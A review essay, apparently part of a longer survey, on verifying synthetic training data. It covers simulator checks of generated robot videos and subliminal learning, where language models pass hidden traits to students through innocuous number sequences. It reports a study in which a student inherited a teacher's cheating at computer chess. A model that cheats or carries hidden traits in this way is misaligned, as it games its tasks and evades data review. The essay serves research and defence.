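Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, check each generated recording before a policy learns from it. From a few photographs of a real scene, they build a matching scene in a physics simulator. A program collects 100 to 150 recordings per task in the simulator, and they fine-tune a video world model on these recordings. The model then generates realistic videos of the robot doing the task, and a second network infers the robot's actions from each video. The simulator replays those actions, and the program keeps a recording only if its actions complete the task.

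This check catches false successes that look convincing on video. In one example, the world model showed a successful grasp, but the simulator showed the gripper in the wrong place. Deleting failures makes sense here because the recordings train a policy that copies actions, not a world model that has to predict their results.

Jiang and colleagues tested seven tasks on a real robot, using two types of policy, Diffusion Policy and the vision-language-action model π0.5. They also replaced some of the verified recordings with ones that had failed the check. The table shows average success across the tasks, calculated from their results:

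| Share of training recordings that passed the check | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 24% |

Copying bad actions may explain only part of the decline, because the mixed datasets apparently also had fewer good examples. Training another policy on only the verified half would separate the two effects.

In familiar settings, policies trained on 50 real demonstrations per task did better than those trained on the same number of verified synthetic recordings (54% against 43% for Diffusion Policy, and 64% against 55% for π0.5). In new settings, the policies trained on verified synthetic recordings did better, with average success rates of 36% against 7.1% for Diffusion Policy and 49% against 16.4% for π0.5. Jiang and colleagues report the 7.1% average, but their results for the individual tasks average 4.3%.

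This is good evidence that the synthetic recordings were useful, but the comparison favours them because Jiang and colleagues used an image generator to vary the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting only in the synthetic recordings. The result may therefore be another example of the benefit of broader coverage. Editing the real demonstrations in the same way would show whether the generated movements add anything.

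The check also depends on the simulator. If the simulator's friction differs from real friction, a grasp that would slip in reality could pass the check. A few real demonstrations helped make up for such differences, and policies trained on these plus 50 synthetic recordings did about as well as policies trained on 50 real ones.

### Traits that no reader can see

A simulator can detect a failed grasp because the failure has a visible result. Some traits pass between language models through data that appears to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and co-authors first reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

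1. A "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction that it loves owls, followed by requests to continue sequences of numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. A "student", which starts from the same model as the teacher, trains on the requests and the remaining answers. It never receives the instruction about owls.
4. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

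The student often names owls, even though its training data doesn't mention any animal.

A simplified network shows how this could happen. Suppose raising one internal parameter, w, makes both the number 087 and the word "owl" more likely. The instruction about owls has a similar effect to raising w, so the teacher writes 087 slightly more often. Training a copy of the network to produce the same numbers raises w, which makes "owl" more likely. In a network with different starting parameters, the parameter that affects 087 might have no effect on "owl". Researchers still disagree about how the transfer works in real models.

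The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model told to love cats. When they adjusted all of a student's parameters, it named cats only 3% of the time, compared with 87% when they trained only a very small add-on to the network. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on such add-ons, known as low-rank adapters. But Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer without an adapter when they used 500,000 sequences.

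More complex traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also induced a teacher to cheat at computer chess and used it to generate number sequences. A student trained on these tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

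### How much a shared starting model matters

Cloud and co-authors found that the preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), examines this same-model condition in models with 160 million parameters. They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students, which had trained on numbers from an unmodified model.

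| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting model therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues found that the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so such transfer may be weaker in ordinary use. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen numbers, transfer wasn't consistently stronger between pairs of the same model.

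This suggests that the risk is greatest when developers fine-tune a model on the output of a closely related model. It is probably lower when they use generated text to pretrain a new model, since the new model doesn't share the teacher's starting parameters.

### Inspecting data and recording its source

Reviewers can't rule out a hidden trait by reading the data, because no single record has to contain it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. In their 160-million-parameter models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, so much of the signal was in the frequencies. Only 5% to 36% remained in a group of larger models, where the order or context of the numbers seems to matter more.

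Inspection may work better for ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a preference was still passed on after a language model tried to remove every hint of it from the teacher's answers. Later researchers found subtle traces in the remaining text that people and language models could often identify. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the requests cover many subjects.

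Developers therefore need to test the trained model in varied ways, as well as testing its data. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. The student named wolves about 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but only 13% of the time without that instruction. Feng and colleagues found that some students didn't name their animal when asked for a favourite but still mentioned it in answers to everyday questions. They also warn that a dataset can seem safe with one training method and pass on a trait with another.

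Records of where data came from can supply information that the text doesn't. For each generated item, a developer could record the model and version that produced it, that model's starting point, any hidden instructions, and the filters applied afterwards. If the model later turned out to be misaligned, the developer could find everything it had written and retrain without that data. The records would also help developers keep original data separate from generated data and investigate deliberate contamination of the training data.

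The records should also cover how the teacher was trained. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass on very different amounts of the preference, depending on how their training documents had expressed it. Developers can keep such records for data they generate, but they usually can't reconstruct them for pages collected from the web.
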